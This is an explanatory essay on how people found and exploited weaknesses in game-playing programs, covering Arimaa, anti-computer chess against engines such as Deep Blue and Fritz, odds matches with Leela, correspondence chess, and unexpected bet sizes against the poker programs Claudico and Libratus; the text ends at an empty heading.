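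Chess960 draws the starting position at random, so the opponent almost certainly has not analysed it, and neither player has to choose an inferior move to reach it. Both players lose the use of their prepared analysis, though, so the draw favours whichever of them relied less on preparation. If two players have equal ratings in ordinary chess but one owes 40 more rating points to preparation, the less reliant player could expect to score about 0.557 per game in Chess960.

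In Chess960, an engine loses at most its stored opening book, because it can still search during the game. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained did worse in Chess960 only because it could not search. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Chess960 Result & Develop Opening Themes* (Deo and Dwivedi, 2023) drew on 480,000 games between engines, 500 from each of the 960 starting positions. Chess960 may even make cheating more valuable, because a player who secretly consults an engine has good moves from the start, while an honest opponent no longer has prepared engine moves to reply with.

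### A game designed to be hard for computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. He intended the game to be difficult for computers but playable with an ordinary chess set.

In Arimaa, each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, in descending order of strength. On each turn a player can make up to four steps, with one piece or several, each to an adjacent square. A stronger piece can push or pull a weaker enemy piece, and it freezes a weaker enemy piece beside it unless that piece has a friendly piece next to it. Four squares on the board are traps, and a piece on a trap is removed from the board if no friendly piece stands beside it. A player normally wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board.

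Each player also chooses how to set up their sixteen pieces on the two nearest rows. There are 64,864,800 possible arrangements, so a programmer can't usefully store an opening book. The program therefore loses stored coverage, as a human does in Chess960. The four-step turn also restricts searched coverage. *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* (2024) puts the average number of possible moves at around 17,000 a turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Examining every possibility one turn ahead in Arimaa would therefore take a program about as much work as looking 2.7 half-moves ahead in chess.

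A large number of moves doesn't by itself favour people, who can't examine 17,000 moves either. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (2015), the programmer David Wu explains why people coped better. The pieces move slowly, so the board changes little relative to the number of choices, and a person can make plans and recognise familiar patterns from one turn to the next. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, and long stretches of a game depend on small improvements in the placing of pieces, which the early programs judged badly. Strong human players learned to keep the position closed and build up an advantage too slowly for the program's search to detect.

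### Eleven years of human wins

According to Syed (2015), the offer of a $10,000 prize for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020 was published in 2003. The rules in *2004 Arimaa Challenge* required the program to run on a standard computer costing no more than about $1,000, because Syed wanted to reward better software rather than faster machines. They also favoured the human, who could study the program's play between games, while its developers could not alter it by hand. Each year's leading programs then became available for anyone to play against, so the following year's defenders could practise on them.

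Syed won the first match 8–0 against Bomb, a program by David Fotland. In later matches, the program normally played three games against each of three humans. According to the results in *The Arimaa Challenge*, humans won all eleven matches from 2004 to 2014 and took 82 of the 97 games. The programs' yearly wins were 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2. These figures overstate how well the programs did, since at least four of their fifteen wins came in games where the human had given up a piece at the start as a handicap. One of the 2014 defenders, who specialised in beating programs and had played too few humans to have a reliable ranking, won two of his three games.

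The long run of human victories was partly due to a lack of competition. Fotland (2015) recalls that Bomb won the first five computer championships and lost to the humans five times in a row. Wu adds that Fotland stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, yet Bomb remained the best program until 2008. For about three of the eleven years, the human players were improving against a program that was essentially unchanged, and they won 9–0 in 2008.

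### How Sharp won

Wu first entered his program, Sharp, in 2008, according to the *Alumni profile* published by Harvard's engineering school. Syed had hoped that Arimaa would force programmers to invent new kinds of AI. Sharp instead used the same basic search as strong chess programs, and Wu spent years making that search more selective.

A search that tries good moves first can quickly discard most of the others. In 2011 Wu trained a statistical model on several thousand games by strong human players to predict which move an expert would choose. In a typical position the model ranked more than 16,000 moves, and the expert's choice was in the top 1 per cent about 81 per cent of the time and in the top 20 per cent more than 99 per cent of the time. The human players had unintentionally supplied the data that made so many moves manageable.

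The model took about a tenth of a second per position, too slow to use except at the start of the search. For the 2015 contest Wu wrote a large set of faster rules that generated the moves most likely to matter, such as those that threatened a capture or defended a trap. These were only about 3 per cent of the legal moves, but by the program's own evaluation they preserved about 97 per cent of an expert move's advantage over doing nothing. Sharp could then search the remaining moves less deeply. This change alone added 80 Elo points in games against earlier versions of the program. Wu gained almost another 80 by getting Sharp to place each piece near the enemy pieces it could most efficiently dominate, a principle that human players had long understood.

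He also dealt with a trick that people used to rescue lost games. A player who was far behind would sacrifice several pieces to start an attack with a rabbit in one corner. Older programs added up the advantages on the whole board, so they happily captured the pieces and underestimated the attack. Sharp's new evaluation estimated Gold's chance of winning as

*g* + *p* × (1 − *g* − *s*),

where *g* and *s* are the chances that Gold's or Silver's immediate attack decides the game, and *p* is Gold's chance of winning if neither does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gold can play safely, with *p* at 0.90 and *s* at 0.05, or take the offered pieces, which raises *p* to 0.95 but *s* to 0.30. If Gold has no attack, so that *g* is zero, the safe move is worth 0.855 and the capture only 0.665. A program that looked only at *p* would have taken the pieces.

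The new formula added only about 15 points in self-play. It was probably worth more against people, because human opponents, unlike earlier versions of Sharp, looked for such tricks.

Altogether, Sharp gained about 400 points against its previous version in a year. Its rating on the Arimaa site at the slower time control, which also reflected games against other opponents, rose by 315 points, from 2172 to 2487. It won 18 games in a row against other programs and then beat the three human defenders 7–2, clinching the prize on 18 April 2015. The humans had won 7–2 the previous year, so that match gave little indication of this result.

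Wu thought that Sharp had probably needed some luck and was not yet clearly superior to the best humans. That July, he expected a team of human players to be the favourites in an exhibition game with a week allowed for each move. He also told Harvard SEAS that there was a substantial chance that a human player would reach the top again. The annual challenge ended with Sharp's victory, so humans had no further official match in which to try.

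### How long the protection lasted

People stayed ahead of the programs for about eleven years from the first match, but a few hobbyists did most of the work on those programs, using cheap computers and competing for a modest prize. Wu needed seven years of part-time work from his first entry. The relevant measure is therefore the work needed to adapt a program to the new game, which the number of years indicates only roughly. A mathematical proof that the game is hard doesn't measure this work either. *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* places the game, generalised to boards of any size, in a class of problems thought to be intractable to solve perfectly, but Sharp only had to play better than people on a board of 64 squares.

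A designer who tried the same thing now could expect it to work for much less time. Wu had to write thousands of lines of code specific to Arimaa and rely on records of expert games. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed neither in 2017, when it learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, given only the rules. Wu later wrote KataGo (Chessprogramming wiki, *David J. Wu*), which also trains through self-play. Such a program can start learning a new game as soon as someone has written down the rules, when human players also have little experience of it.

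## Grandmasters against chess engines

Until the early 2000s, the best human players could beat chess engines, and many changed their style to do it. This style became known as anti-computer chess. Players left the engine's stored openings early and aimed for positions that it would evaluate wrongly even after calculating.

### How an engine of the 1990s chose its moves

For roughly the first ten moves, an engine took its replies from an opening book, its equivalent of a player's opening file. Levene and Bar-Ilan explain in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* that programmers built these books from large databases of games. They weighed each move by its popularity, its results, the strength of its players and how recently it had been played. For games without such databases, programmers had the engine generate a book by searching. One method examined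 only the highest-scoring moves further, so an opponent could "drop out" of the book after a few moves by choosing a slightly worse one. A later method also covered moves within a set margin of the best.

Once out of its book, the engine searched ahead to a roughly fixed depth and scored the positions it reached with a formula its programmers had written by hand. The formula added up material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and made smaller adjustments for factors such as king safety and weak pawns.

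By trying good moves first, an engine can discard so many branches that each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about 5.9, the square root of the 35 or so moves possible in a typical position. In 1997 Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. The depth *n* that it could reach in that time is given by

5.9^*n* = 3.6 × 10^10,

so *n* is a little under 14 half-moves, or seven moves by each side. This is only a rough figure, since Deep Blue followed checks and captures further than quiet moves. A machine ten times as fast would have gained little more than one half-move.

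### Slow plans and blocked positions

Errors caused by stopping a search too soon are called the horizon effect. An engine might detect a slow plan only when it was too late to defend. It could also make its own position worse. For example, an engine bound to lose a bishop within the next ten half-moves might give up a pawn to delay this by two half-moves, just enough to push the loss outside its search. It would then lose both the pawn and the bishop.

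Blocked positions caused a different problem. Suppose the engine has a rook against a bishop, which its formula scores as +2, but locked pawns stop its pieces from getting through. Chess players call such a defence a fortress. Every line the engine examines ends with the same material on the board, so the score stays at +2 whether it looks ten half-moves ahead or thirty.

The fifty-move rule can then turn this misjudgement into a loss. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the engine scores a draw as zero. Once its search reaches that draw, the engine will choose a move that restarts the count and keeps its score above zero, even if the move gives away a pawn and opens the position for the opponent.

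Open positions full of captures and threats suited the engine, because the important events came soon enough for it to calculate them. The Independent's *Chess*, a column on Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue in the first game of their 1996 match, criticised him for opening the position on move two. It also suggested that his bishop move on move ten was meant to get the machine out of its opening book, but did "more harm than good".

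### Leaving the opening book

At the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship in Hong Kong, a prototype of Deep Blue lost an important last-round game to Fritz 3 just after leaving its opening book. Fritz 3 was running on an ordinary 90 MHz Pentium, according to Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*. Deep Blue designer Feng-hsiung Hsu described what went wrong in a message posted soon afterwards, *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* (Hsu, 1995).

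In a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence, Fritz pushed a pawn to f4 before developing its bishop to g7, instead of after. White normally castles in this line, but castling is a mistake after the early pawn push. The IBM team's database contained the position along with White's correct reply, a pawn move to g3 or c3. But the opening book generated automatically from that database stopped right after the pawn push, so the machine had to calculate its own reply and castled.

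The prototype's chess chips also could not detect repeated positions. Hsu thought the machine would otherwise have avoided castling, which allowed Black at least a draw by repetition. The machine later found a move that might have held the position, but the telephone link failed before the team received it. After the restart, the machine did not have enough time to find the move again. In an analysis posted in *The blunders in 1995 chess programs, Deep Blue vs fritz*, a later engine evaluates Black's advantage at about six pawns by move 16.

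Fritz conceded very little, because its move order often leads back to the usual positions. The surprise worked, but with a good deal of luck. Hsu recalled that the prototype had "pretty much clobbered" Fritz in test games, and he promised that the team would take book preparation very seriously. For the 1997 match against Kasparov, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin refined Deep Blue's book, which contained about 4,000 positions. Levene and Bar-Ilan add that statistics from a large collection of games also influenced the machine's choices outside this book. Deep Blue therefore no longer lacked guidance when a game left the hand-made book.

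Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue with an opening that, according to The Independent, was designed to keep the two sides' pieces apart and avoid complications. Commentators at the match used the chess program Fritz to follow the play. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a University of Alberta report, notes that Fritz's evaluations of this game differed greatly from the experts'.

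Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recount in *A new era* that, before game 2, Kasparov decided to play a variation of the Ruy Lopez that he did not expect Deep Blue to find in its database. Deep Blue outplayed him and won.

In game 3 Kasparov began with 1.d3, a pawn move that strong players hardly ever choose. He hoped that Deep Blue would play the opening poorly if it had to work out the moves itself. The move gave up much of White's usual advantage, and Deep Blue replied sensibly and drew. Kasparov also drew game 4, in which he answered 1.e4 with two small pawn moves and then, as the grandmaster John Nunn observed in his notes, built a barricade of pawns in the centre. Kasparov later wrote, "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess."

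After five games the score was level. In game 6, Kasparov attacked a white knight with a pawn on move seven (7...h6), although White could reply by sacrificing the knight for a lasting attack. *Kasparov's ruin* suggests that he assumed the machine would retreat, because it could not calculate a clear gain from the sacrifice. But Deep Blue's programmers had added this line to its opening book the day before, so the machine sacrificed the knight without having to calculate. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

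Kasparov had few ways to check what the machine had covered. IBM did not give him the machine's recent games, and the rules let the programmers change it between games.

### Kramnik and Kasparov against commercial engines

Vladimir Kramnik had much better information in October 2002, when he played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a later version of the engine that had won in Hong Kong. The developers had frozen the program before the match, and he had practised against a copy for several months. He could also adjourn a long game overnight and analyse the position with his copy.

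Kramnik drew game 1 and won the next two. As White in game 2, he exchanged queens on move eight, which gave up most of his opening advantage but removed the piece most useful for sudden attacks. He then built a long-term advantage that Fritz's search did not detect in time. He won game 3 as Black in a similar way, again without queens.

In game 5 Kramnik lost a piece through a simple blunder, although his opening had worked well enough. In game 6 he abandoned the method. From a good position he sacrificed a knight for an attack, the kind of play engines defended against best, and Fritz found the defence. Kramnik resigned, but later analysis indicated that he could probably have drawn. The match ended 4–4, despite his early successes and the favourable terms.

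Kasparov's two matches in 2003 also ended level. In January, against Deep Junior, he used an unusual move order in game 3 to take the program out of its opening book. ChessBase's *Deep Junior strikes back* describes how he got a good position from the opening, let the program equalise, then missed a checkmate and lost. It adds that grandmasters most often lost to engines by failing to win excellent positions against near-perfect defence.

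In November Kasparov played four games against X3D Fritz, and in the third the method worked almost perfectly. Playing White, he pushed his queenside pawns until they locked that side of the board. He gave up some flexibility but little else, because Black's pieces had no room there. Fritz's search found no immediate danger, and it moved its pieces back and forth while Kasparov won a pawn and slowly prepared to advance his own pawns. He won in 45 moves. He had lost game 2 after a blunder, and the other two games were draws.

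Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka in 2008 because it weakened its own position to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. They were playing blitz on the Internet Chess Club, with three minutes each for the whole game. Nakamura, playing Black, gave up material to lock the position completely, and could then move his pieces back and forth almost without thinking. Rybka was ahead on material and scored its position as winning, so it loosened the position and gave material back rather than allow the draw. Nakamura eventually broke through and won after 271 moves. He had given up enough material to lose an ordinary game, and his plan would have gained only a draw if Rybka had kept making waiting moves.

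These famous games are a biased sample, because people remember the successes. The annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where equal numbers of people and programs played each other, give a broader picture. The early tournaments included specialists in anti-computer play. Humans scored 62 per cent of the points in 1991 but slightly less than half in 1997, even though more masters and grandmasters took part in the later tournaments.

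### Why the method stopped working

In 2005, Hydra, an engine with special hardware, beat world number seven Michael Adams 5½–½. That November, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions.

A year later Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn, losing two games and drawing four. He again had a copy of the program to test, and he could watch Fritz's display while it was still using its opening book. He steered the first five games into slow positional play and may have missed a win in the first. In the second he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game to level the match, he chose the sharper Sicilian Defence and lost badly. No top player has since played a serious match against a leading engine on equal terms.

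One reason is that engines now search much further ahead. Programmers learned to skip unpromising branches more aggressively, so each extra half-move multiplies the work by a smaller factor. If that factor falls from 5.9 to 2, the 36 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes are enough to search about 35 half-moves ahead instead of 14, which brings many slow plans within reach of the search.

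Engines have also become better at evaluating positions. They used to rely on a few hundred hand-written rules, but Stockfish and its rivals now use neural networks trained on huge numbers of positions. A network can learn that a rook has little value behind locked pawns, or that a cramped position tends to get worse, without searching for the moves that prove it.

The quiet opening still put the human at a disadvantage. In the pay-off condition, the opponent's loss *L* shrank while the cost *c* stayed the same or grew, because a better engine is harder to hold off from a passive position. The human also had to play accurately for several hours, and the blunders in Bahrain and Bonn show how difficult that was even for a champion.

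Engines still misjudge some positions. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish rated an attacking position a virtually certain win, although its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, had found a defence. Engines also give winning scores to some fortresses. But a person would have to reach such a position without losing first, and a fortress normally secures only a draw.

### Games in which the engine starts with less

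Grandmasters now mostly play engines at odds, meaning that the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Four years later the volunteers behind Leela, an engine that learned chess through self-play, trained a network for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela, also without a knight, won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each and ten seconds added per move.

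Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14–2. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports that Nakamura then lost another by 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Kaufman adds that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

People do much better with more time. Awonder Liang scored one win, seven draws and six losses at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games played with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Joel Benjamin, who had worked on Deep Blue's opening book, then played eight games at a classical time control. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a score of 4–3 to Benjamin before the last game, so he could at worst tie.

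In the largest classical test, in November 2025, 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela at rook odds at a club in Jerusalem. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the players who beat Leela exchanged pieces until they reached endgames where their extra material decided the game. None of them had an accuracy score below 97 per cent on Lichess in the games they won. Most of the players who lost overlooked something in complicated positions, either because the positions were hard to calculate or because they were short of time.

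Kaufman estimates that, in classical chess, knight odds make an even match for a grandmaster rated about 2600, and rook odds for a player rated about 2400. The knight-odds estimate is less certain because only two games in Jerusalem were played at those odds. He also compared Leela's performance at rook odds in Jerusalem with its blitz games against top grandmasters, and estimated the effect of the extra thinking time at about 600 Elo points.

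In a blitz challenge that ended in March 2026, the engine Leela started without its queen and its human opponents without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela often steered games towards closed positions, where opponents could not see how to win without giving material back. Closed positions once helped people outmanoeuvre engines, but they now give Leela time to wait for a human mistake. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. The prize went to the first player to make a plus score over 30 consecutive games, and only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, managed it. He scored 20–14 overall at three minutes plus one second a move.

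### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players can take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines throughout. A player therefore gains almost nothing by leaving the opponent's prepared analysis. If players could still win by steering towards the right kind of position, those wins should appear in the results of the federation's world championship finals.

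The draw rates for the first 32 finals come from game counts published by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA). The two most recent figures come from the federation's official reports.

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54.4% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 93.4% |
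| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024–, unfinished | about 57 | 100% |

Even these rates overstate how often anybody outplayed an opponent. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, apparently by forfeiting them. Excluding his games and a win caused by a clerical error, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found only one ordinary decisive result. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins in the 33rd final to the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other sixteen players drew all 120 games among themselves, and ten of them shared the title. In the 34th final, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

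Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, had earlier beaten strong opponents by finding what their engines missed. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a position in which engines favoured castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. The defender could draw that endgame by blockading the dark squares. Edwards moved his rook instead and reached a different endgame that was winning, though the win was much further ahead than the engines could search.

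In the final, Edwards tried something similar against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that let Edwards manoeuvre for a long time behind fixed pawns. He planned to induce Osipov to advance a pawn on the b-file step by step until White could break through on the other side. By move 71 the pawn had moved two squares. Edwards believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so Osipov could have claimed a draw first. Edwards tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying and failing to win one game in this final.

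These results are strong evidence that steering rarely wins when both players can keep consulting engines. But chess is very probably a draw with best play, so a player can be pushed into a slightly worse position and still draw. Steering may therefore gain a small advantage that doesn't show up in the results.

Organisers are trying two ways of making small advantages count. One is to start games from prescribed, unbalanced openings. *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) discusses a recent event of this kind, in which a participant expected almost no draws. The other is to score draws differently. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a 78-game tournament to test a scoring system devised by the physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw with equal material 2–2, and a draw in which one player finishes ahead on material 3–1.

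## Unexpected bet sizes against poker programs

Unlike chess engines, the best poker programs of the early 2010s played most of each hand from a strategy their developers had computed in advance. That strategy included only a few bet sizes, so an opponent could get outside it by betting a different amount.

The game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each receive two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards, first three together and then two one at a time. There are four rounds of betting, one before the shared cards appear and one after each deal. A player can fold (give up the pot), match the opponent's bet, or raise. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any whole number of chips, from a small minimum up to all the chips they have.

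Before each hand one player puts in a compulsory bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. In the matches described below, the big blind was 100 chips and each player started every hand with 20,000. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of a whole big blind and half of one.

### Solving a smaller game

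Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has around 10^13 decision points. Researchers essentially solved it in 2015. The solution took more than 900 processor-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). The no-limit game has about 10^161 decision points, and Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a computer could not go through them even once.

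Developers therefore solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. It allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions or multiples of the pot, and treats similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, as identical. The program plays this smaller game against itself until its strategy is close to an equilibrium. An opponent could then gain little against it, but this protection applies only within the smaller game.

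A longer list of bet sizes would leave smaller gaps, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. Three sizes at each of four successive bets give 81 sequences, and six sizes give 1,296. Developers always have to leave out most of the bets an opponent could make.

### Translating an unlisted bet

Researchers call a bet outside the list "off-tree", because it has no branch in the tree of sequences that the program has solved. The program has to translate it into a listed bet and look up the reply to that. The simplest method is to round to the nearest size, but *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) showed that this can make a program very exploitable. If the list contains bets of one and two times the pot, the program treats a bet of 1.49 times the pot as a pot-sized bet. An opponent with a strong hand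 can bet almost half a pot more without making the program any more likely to fold.

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing between the neighbouring sizes at random, with probabilities that depend on how close each one is. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later derived a better formula for those probabilities, which they named the pseudo-harmonic mapping. With all sizes measured in pots, a bet *x* between listed sizes *A* and *B* counts as *A* with probability

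(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)),

and otherwise as *B*. Take a bet of 1,500 chips into a pot of 1,000, with listed sizes of one and two pots. Then *A* = 1, *B* = 2 and *x* = 1.5, and the formula gives

(0.5 × 2) / (1 × 2.5) = 0.4.

The program treats the 1,500-chip bet as 1,000 chips 40 per cent of the time and as 2,000 chips 60 per cent of the time, although 1,500 is halfway between them.

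The reason for this uneven split is bluffing. A player who bluffs with a bet of *x* pots wins one pot if the opponent folds and loses *x* if the opponent calls, so the bluff breaks even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + *x*). That is 1/2 for a bet of one pot, 2/5 for one and a half pots and 1/3 for two pots. A program that calls half the time when it reads the bet as one pot, and a third of the time when it reads it as two, calls with probability

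0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4,

which is the correct 2/5. In this simple model, the opponent can't make bluffing profitable by picking an unlisted size.

But the program now has the wrong pot size. If it calls the 1,500-chip bet, the pot contains 4,000 chips. The program then looks up its play for a pot of 3,000 if it read the bet as 1,000, or 5,000 if it read the bet as 2,000. Later bets in the hand are fractions of the pot, so the error can grow.

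The call may also be a mistake. The program calls about as often as it should, but with some of the wrong hands. If its hand wins 35 per cent of the time and there is no further betting, calling a bet of 1,000 would gain 0.35 × 2,000 − 0.65 × 1,000 = 50 chips on average. Calling the actual bet of 1,500 loses 0.65 × 1,500 − 0.35 × 2,500 = 100 chips on average.

### What the professionals did to Claudico

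In April and May 2015, four leading specialists in the game, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico at a Pittsburgh casino. Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had built it at Carnegie Mellon University. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, and the second time a different professional held the cards Claudico had held the first time.

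Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic mapping, and *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes two hands in which the mapping went badly wrong. In one, Claudico had put in close to 10,000 chips before the first shared cards appeared, but it looked up a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000 because it had translated a raise down to a smaller size. It folded an ace and a four. At the real pot size, Claudico needed to win only about 25 per cent of the time to justify a call, and it would have won about 33 per cent of the time against its opponent's pair of nines.

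In the other hand, the opponent's raise was slightly below the smallest one on Claudico's list. The mapping had about a 3 per cent chance of treating it as a call, and it did so here. Claudico later folded a good hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips. Ganzfried and Polk went through the logs and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed.

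The professionals looked for such errors deliberately. Les told Card Player magazine that they made "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they had found some that confused the program. *Jason Les* (Pempus, 2015) reports that they knew Claudico had strategies only for certain fractions of the pot and rounded anything in between. They also knew it did not adjust to its opponents, so they could repeat whatever worked. An odd size costs the bettor little, since betting 90 per cent of the pot is seldom much worse than betting the whole pot. In the pay-off condition, *c* was small and *p* stayed close to 1 for as long as the professionals kept using the same gap.

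They found a second weakness in the way Claudico grouped its cards. If three spades are showing and a player holds the ace of spades, called a blocker, the opponent can't have the best flush. Claudico didn't fully account for blockers when choosing hands to bluff with, so Les could sometimes tell from his own cards that a huge bet was probably a bluff. Partway through the match, the developers therefore stopped Claudico from making its largest bets. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the professionals' analysis, those bets had been making money.

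The humans won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb. The result was statistically significant at the 90 per cent level but not at 95 per cent, and Carnegie Mellon University called it a statistical tie. Nobody worked out how much of the margin came from odd bet sizes, but Polk seems to have considered the misread pots Claudico's biggest weakness. He thought it played best in the last betting round, when it solved the rest of the hand during play, using the real size of the pot.

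### Local best response

Poker programs used to compete mainly against each other, which gave little indication of how much a determined opponent could win. Lisý and Bowling therefore built an attacker called local best response, which can look up how likely the program it is playing is to take each action with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Each time the program acts, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each pair. If the program raises, for example, the hands it often raises with become more likely.

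The attacker then picks the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody bets afterwards. This assumption is crude, so the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The table gives those winnings in mbb. In both columns the attacker could bet only in the last two rounds, because it did better against most of the programs when it waited. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Every match between the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb. The two Hyperborean programs are University of Alberta entries from earlier years.

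| Program | Attacker bets only the pot or all its chips | Attacker chooses from 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Test program with no card grouping | −536 | 2,403 |

Every competition program lost at least four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it head to head.

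Most of these losses did not come from unlisted bets. The attacker took about 4,000 mbb from Slumbot by exploiting the way it grouped its cards, using two bet sizes that were almost certainly on Slumbot's list. The last row shows the effect of bet sizes alone. The test program distinguished every hand but had solved the game only for bets of the pot or all its chips. The attacker lost when it kept to those two bets, but won 2,403 mbb when it could choose from 56 sizes. It still won 1,981 mbb when the test program translated bets at random instead of rounding.

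The professionals' winnings of 92 mbb against Claudico are much smaller by comparison. They had to infer its strategy from the hands they saw, while the attacker could look it up. A large weakness may therefore be of little use to opponents who can't examine the program.

### How Libratus closed the gaps

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Libratus, solved much of each hand while playing it. This is harder in poker than in chess. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains why with a small game. One player secretly sees a coin toss and can either sell the coin or let the opponent guess how it landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. If selling is worth 50 cents after heads and minus 50 cents after tails, the opponent should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. If the two sale values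 are swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, although the guessing part of the game is the same. A poker program likewise can't work out the rest of a hand without considering what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier.

Libratus dealt with this in three stages.

Before the match, the program computed a strategy for the whole game, which its developers called the blueprint. It did this by playing a simplified version of the game against itself. For each action, it kept a running total of how much better or worse that action would have done than its average play, and it chose actions with better totals more often. The blueprint distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds and included many bet sizes for those rounds. In the third round, it sorted 55 million card combinations into 2.5 million groups. The calculation took about 15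 million computing hours, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

From the third betting round onwards, Libratus used the blueprint only as a source of estimates and worked out a new strategy for the hand in progress, without grouping cards. When the opponent made an unlisted bet, it added that exact bet to the game and solved again, as follows:

1. For each hand that the opponent might hold, it took from the blueprint an estimate of how much that hand was worth to the opponent with the best listed bet.
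2. It set up a smaller game in which the opponent could either accept that value or play on after the unlisted bet, with the pot at its true size.
3. It looked for a strategy that made playing on no better for the opponent than accepting, whatever hand the opponent held.

Libratus repeated this after every further unlisted bet. If the estimates are wrong by at most some amount, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most twice that amount above the lowest that any solution of the remaining hand could achieve. This guarantee does not cover a shortcut Libratus took when it first reached the third round, which was to assume that its opponent had followed the blueprint so far.

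Brown and Sandholm compared two ways of responding to unexpected bets in a reduced form of poker with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They left the 0.75-pot bet off the list of sizes one player was prepared for. That player's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) with the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which treats an unlisted bet as one of the listed sizes. Solving again each time the opponent made the unlisted bet reduced it to 119 mbb.

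In the first two rounds, Libratus still had to translate most unlisted bets because too much of the hand remained to solve during play. At the end of each day, its third stage ranked the unlisted sizes that opponents had used in the first round, giving priority to those used often and those furthest from any listed size. A supercomputer then worked overnight on replies to the top three. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the new size and its replies to the blueprint. TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* notes that large gaps sometimes took more than one night to fill.

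### The 2017 match

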